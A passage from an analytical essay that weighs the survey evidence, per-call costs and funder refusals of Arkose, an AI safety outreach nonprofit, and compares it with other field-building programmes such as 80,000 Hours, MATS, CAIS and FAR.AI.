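The names of funders have stayed useful for longer than the individual grants. Schmidt Sciences, which Arkose listed, was still funding new work in 2026. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) covered projects of up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million. It also ran a joint call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, another funder on Arkose's page. In that call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the foundation offered up to $1 million per project. Both calls have now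 closed, so even a list from early 2026 would need revising.

The papers page is still a reasonable introduction to the main problems, but not to recent results. Its newest paper is labelled 2025, and it refers readers to OpenAI's safety report on o1, a 2024 model. More complete guides now exist. In *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong user describes using Anthropic's Claude to build a database of the literature. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes a spreadsheet of research agendas and papers, though Arb calls the review "too long to read". A busy professor might still prefer Arkose's 20 papers if someone who knows the field updated the list.

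## Judging the results: survey evidence, cost and the funders' refusals

Arkose's main evidence that its calls worked came from a form that participants filled in straight afterwards. Its closing post reported that 78% of the 311 participants said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but a footnote limits this to the 52% who gave feedback. That means about 126 of about 162 respondents reported an acceleration, or 41% of all participants.

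The 78% figure holds for all participants only if the 149 who didn't answer benefited as often as those who did. That seems optimistic, because people who found a call useful have more reason to fill in the form. But 41% is probably too low, since a busy professor may ignore the form even after a useful call.

The share barely changed, even though Brook had taken over from Gates and Arkose was working through less promising names on its list. It was 79% at 161 calls, 79% at 188 and 77% at 223. The quality of the calls may have held up, or the form may have mostly captured general goodwill, which would not vary much from call to call.

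### How large the accelerations were

In August 2024, after 161 calls, Arkose published a breakdown of the 86 answers it had received by then.

| Effect participants expected | Share of answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of up to 3 months | 61.6% | 53 |
| Acceleration of 3 to 12 months | 13.9% | 12 |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3.5% | 3 |
| None of these | 20.9% | 18 |

Most of the expected effects were small. After 223 calls, 42 of 115 people expected to gain one to three months, which was the most common answer. If the share expecting three months or less was still about 62%, roughly 30 more people expected to gain less than a month.

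The three people who reported a change of trajectory could not say how many months it was worth. They could matter more than all the other respondents combined, because a researcher who would never otherwise have worked on safety might contribute for years. All three were among the first 86 people to answer, and none of the next 29 reported such a change.

Measuring the effect in months also fits poorly with Arkose's reasons for contacting newcomers, because people can only be accelerated towards something they would have done eventually. A referred participant who was already planning a move can answer the question, but a researcher who would otherwise never have considered AI safety has no sensible number to give. The percentages Arkose quoted combine both groups.

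### What participants did afterwards

A forecast made just after a call is weak evidence of later work. To answer accurately, participants had to know both when they would get involved and when they would have done so without the call. They had also just received free advice from a friendly person whose organisation would read their answers. "Involvement" could mean anything from reading a few papers to redirecting a research group. In Gates's 2022 follow-up, far more people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs than reported taking a new action at work.

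Arkose therefore sent a second form after six months, and reported 12 replies in its first funding appeal. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These answers are better evidence because they describe actions already taken, although participants still had to judge whether the call had caused them. An application also may not lead to a job, and the same person could appear in both counts.

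About 150 calls were at least six months old by then. If Arkose sent the form to the participants in all of those calls, about 8% had replied. The three people doing new research were a quarter of those who replied, and would be about 2% of everyone who was sent the form.

Arkose later published a graph of six-month survey answers. In its last appeal, it said they showed "a variety of concrete actions" but did not say how many people had replied. When a reader of the closing post asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications, it answered that it was being cautious about data privacy, which made it hard to share specific successes.

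Arkose could have published totals, such as how many participants had won a grant, changed jobs or published a safety paper, without naming anyone. Privacy is a good reason to withhold names, especially those of people whose employers don't know they are thinking of leaving. Arkose did offer prospective donors private summaries of calls with particularly high or low impact, so funders may have seen more than the public did.

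The individual successes Arkose made public were testimonials. Christian Schroeder de Witt, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, wrote on Arkose's home page that Gates had put him in touch with key people in Berkeley and that this had "significantly accelerated" his research. He was already working on AI safety, so his testimonial does not show that Arkose could bring new people into the field.

### Whether the results depended on Gates

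A funder considering Arkose in 2025 would have wanted to know whether it worked as well without its founder, Gates. According to Arkose, 79% of those who gave feedback on a call with Gates reported an acceleration, compared with 76% of the 38 who did so after a call with Brook.

This is encouraging, but 38 answers are too few to show that the two were equally good. Assuming that the other 77 answers concerned Gates's calls, the data are compatible with Brook's rate being anywhere from about 19 percentage points lower than Gates's to 13 points higher. Gates had started with the most promising leads, which counts in Brook's favour. Gates, who founded Arkose and so was not an independent judge, also reviewed some of Brook's calls and was enthusiastic about them.

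### What a call cost

At $25,000 a month and the planned 300 calls a year, each call would cost $1,000, the figure Arkose advertised. That figure included all of the organisation's costs, including the website and follow-up.

Arkose had never kept up that pace. It held 311 calls in about 18 months, or roughly 207 a year, so at $25,000 a month each call would have cost about $1,450. Dividing the two grants Arkose reported, $693,000 in total, by the 311 calls gives an upper bound of about $2,230 per call. This is probably too high, because Arkose still had some money in May 2025.

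| Basis for the cost | Per call | Per reported acceleration, if 41% benefited | Per reported acceleration, if 78% benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose's plan for 300 calls a year | $1,000 | $2,500 | $1,300 |
| $25,000 a month at the actual pace | $1,450 | $3,600 | $1,900 |
| All reported grants | $2,230 | $5,500 | $2,900 |

Even the highest of these prices would be low if the forecasts were accurate. Participants' forecasts in the August 2024 breakdown add up to about 170 months of earlier involvement, counting each range at its midpoint and leaving out the three changes of trajectory. If everyone who didn't answer gained nothing, that is roughly one month per call, and each month would cost about $1,000 to $1,450.

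For comparison, the Constellation residencies on Arkose's opportunities page paid about $8,000 to $25,000 a month. If involvement meant full-time research, Arkose would match the monthly cost of the cheapest residency when about one in eight of the forecast months took place. Many participants would start part-time, though, so the share would need to be higher.

The six-month replies give an even wider range of costs. At its planned cost per call, Arkose paid about $4,000 for each person who did new research if the 12 people who replied were typical, and about $50,000 if the three who reported new research were the only ones among the roughly 150 eligible participants. A higher response rate to the six-month form would have been more useful to a funder than any further detail about the budget.

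### What is known about the refusals

Arkose reported that it fell just short of several funders' bar, but it did not name them and published almost nothing else of what they told it. A reader of the closing post asked why funders had not found the project appealing despite its good survey results. Brook guessed that they might fear poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety, but she expected that several factors were involved.

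Before most of this, in its first appeal, Arkose had listed three ways the project could fail:

- The pool of people to contact might be too small.
- The model might fall below funders' bar even when Arkose carried it out well.
- AI safety might not be short of researchers.

The second is closest to what funders reportedly said, but it does not explain which part of the model they doubted.

Another reader wrote that no other organisation seemed to fill Arkose's niche and that the available data suggested it was doing a good job. This reader accepted that funders have good reasons not to explain every rejection, but wished there were more insight into this one. Without knowing the reasons, anyone planning a similar project cannot tell whether to change the audience, the call or the evidence.

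### What funders' own statements suggest

Funders' public statements can narrow down the possible reasons, but none of the statements below mentions Arkose.

Arkose's type of work was eligible for funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder. Its programme *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers career advising, and Coefficient Giving is also interested in events that reach a "novel audience" or connect experienced professionals with newcomers. According to UC Santa Cruz, grants in this programme average around $300,000, which is what Arkose needed for a year.

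Arkose was asking for $200,000, and this funder had ample money for field-building. Asya Bergal (2026), who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, reported in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

Bergal cites two surveys, which the team ran in 2020 and 2023, as evidence for its views. They asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to, what had influenced their careers. In 2023, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups came first, named by 25% of the 329 respondents, and 80,000 Hours came second, at 20%.

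This method works backwards from people who entered the field, whereas Arkose asked its participants for predictions. It avoids relying on forecasts, but it misses everyone a programme put off. Bergal also warned that the answers may be skewed, partly because organisations doing this kind of work supplied some of the respondents and the funder ran the survey. The results mostly reflected 2020 to 2022, so Arkose could not have appeared in them. A new organisation needs other evidence that people it spoke to went on to do important work, and Arkose published almost none.

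Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short research competitions and helps participants become AI safety researchers, went through its own funding crisis in 2025. It was surprised by how much anecdotes mattered to funders and regretted giving anecdotes too little space in its applications. If Arkose's funders also valued anecdotes, Arkose's caution about individual stories may have hurt its chances of funding, unless it shared enough of them privately.

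Apart's experience also shows that a refusal need not reflect a low opinion of the project. The Long-Term Future Fund turned Apart down because the fund was short of money, even though the grantmaker handling the application had rated it second-highest. Apart wrote that general funding for field-building depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An applicant that just misses the bar at all three has few other funders to approach.

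Funders may also have lacked the staff to explain themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) argues that there "simply aren't enough grantmakers". When the Long-Term Future Fund closed that year, one of its managers wrote in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grantmakers rarely understand an area deeply without many years of experience. This makes it hard for them to become confident in promising ideas that others have overlooked. Cold outreach to professors could be such an idea, but this is conjecture.

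### Would senior researchers be put off?

Brook's guess has some support in what others have written. Bergal lists "alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic" as one way such work can do harm. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* adds that the most capable people may be easier to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' old attitude towards alignment with the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". An unsolicited email offering a call about existential risk could easily provoke that reaction.

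Bergal and 80,000 Hours still think the benefits of field-building usually outweigh the harm. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, though it admits that those who stay away are hard to survey. Arkose considered actively unhelpful calls rare and offered to share examples on request. Neither organisation could measure the effect on people who deleted the email.

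### Is the field short of researchers?

Recent evidence on Arkose's third possible failure is mixed. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. That makes a general shortage of people who want to do research less plausible. But 80,000 Hours also finds that organisations struggle to fill jobs, particularly senior ones, even when hundreds apply. This supports Arkose's view that the shortage is of highly talented researchers.

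Students are a stronger alternative for funders than Arkose's argument implied. In a comment about her post, Bergal wrote that even some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved. An experienced researcher may still be able to lead a project sooner, but the time advantage is smaller if students can contribute that fast.

### What experienced researchers can use in 2026

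The closest alternative to an Arkose call is one-on-one advice from 80,000 Hours, which people have to apply for. Its advisers serve both recent graduates and experienced professionals, and an adviser might speak to a journalist, a lawyer and a political staffer in a single day. This breadth makes the service less suited to discussing how a professor's current research overlaps with AI safety.

Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, gave Bergal an example of how such a call can help. In his second year at university, an 80,000 Hours adviser persuaded him to explore AI safety without first being certain about it, and introduced him to people in the field. He had already known about the subject for years and had friends who cared about it. He then did three internships before taking a job at Anthropic. The call mattered to him, but it was one of many influences, and most people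 Arkose emailed did not have similar influences around them.

MATS offers far more depth, with mentors and an extended period of research. Marius Hobbhahn, who paused his PhD to attend, told Bergal that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he later founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". But MATS is mainly for people early in their careers. Applications have risen about 20-fold in three years, and Transformer reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. MATS also requires people to stop their other work, so it must cost much more per person than a call, and few professors could take part.

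The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) supports researchers mainly with resources, including free access to a computing cluster that can train large AI systems. This could help an academic whose university lacks the hardware. CAIS also offers courses, a newsletter and prizes for new safety benchmarks, and it ran a workshop at NeurIPS in 2022. These are useful to someone who has already decided to try safety research, but they do not include personal advice on where to begin.

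Of the comparable programs, FAR.AI's events have the audience most like Arkose's. Its Alignment Workshops bring together people from industry, academia and government. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (January 2026) announced plans to increase them from two to three a year and add new technical workshops. A workshop lets an established researcher meet peers who already take AI safety seriously, which a call with a field-builder cannot do. Bergal speculates that in-person events with people at a similar career stage often lead participants to more seriously consider changing careers.

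Open Philanthropy recommended $6.65 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and outreach, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. That two-year total is about 11 times Arkose's annual budget. A major funder was therefore willing to pay for reaching researchers in 2025, so doubts about Arkose probably concerned its particular approach or evidence more than the general aim.

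Researchers who want to change careers can also seek money directly. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, took over Coefficient Giving's career-transition grants in September 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). There would also be more money for a new outreach project. Manifund expects the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give $64 million in 2026, up from $35 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving is still accepting applications to its capacity-building programme and promises decisions within three months.

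None of these organisations is known for emailing conference-paper authors directly, as Arkose did. The 80,000 Hours overview of field-building covers fellowships, advising, events, student groups, shared offices and public communication, but no programme of this kind. A small one could still exist with little publicity, as Arkose did in its first months.

Such a programme probably still has people to reach. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. However, Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in academia. As more researchers hear about it from colleagues and students, fewer will need a cold email to get started.
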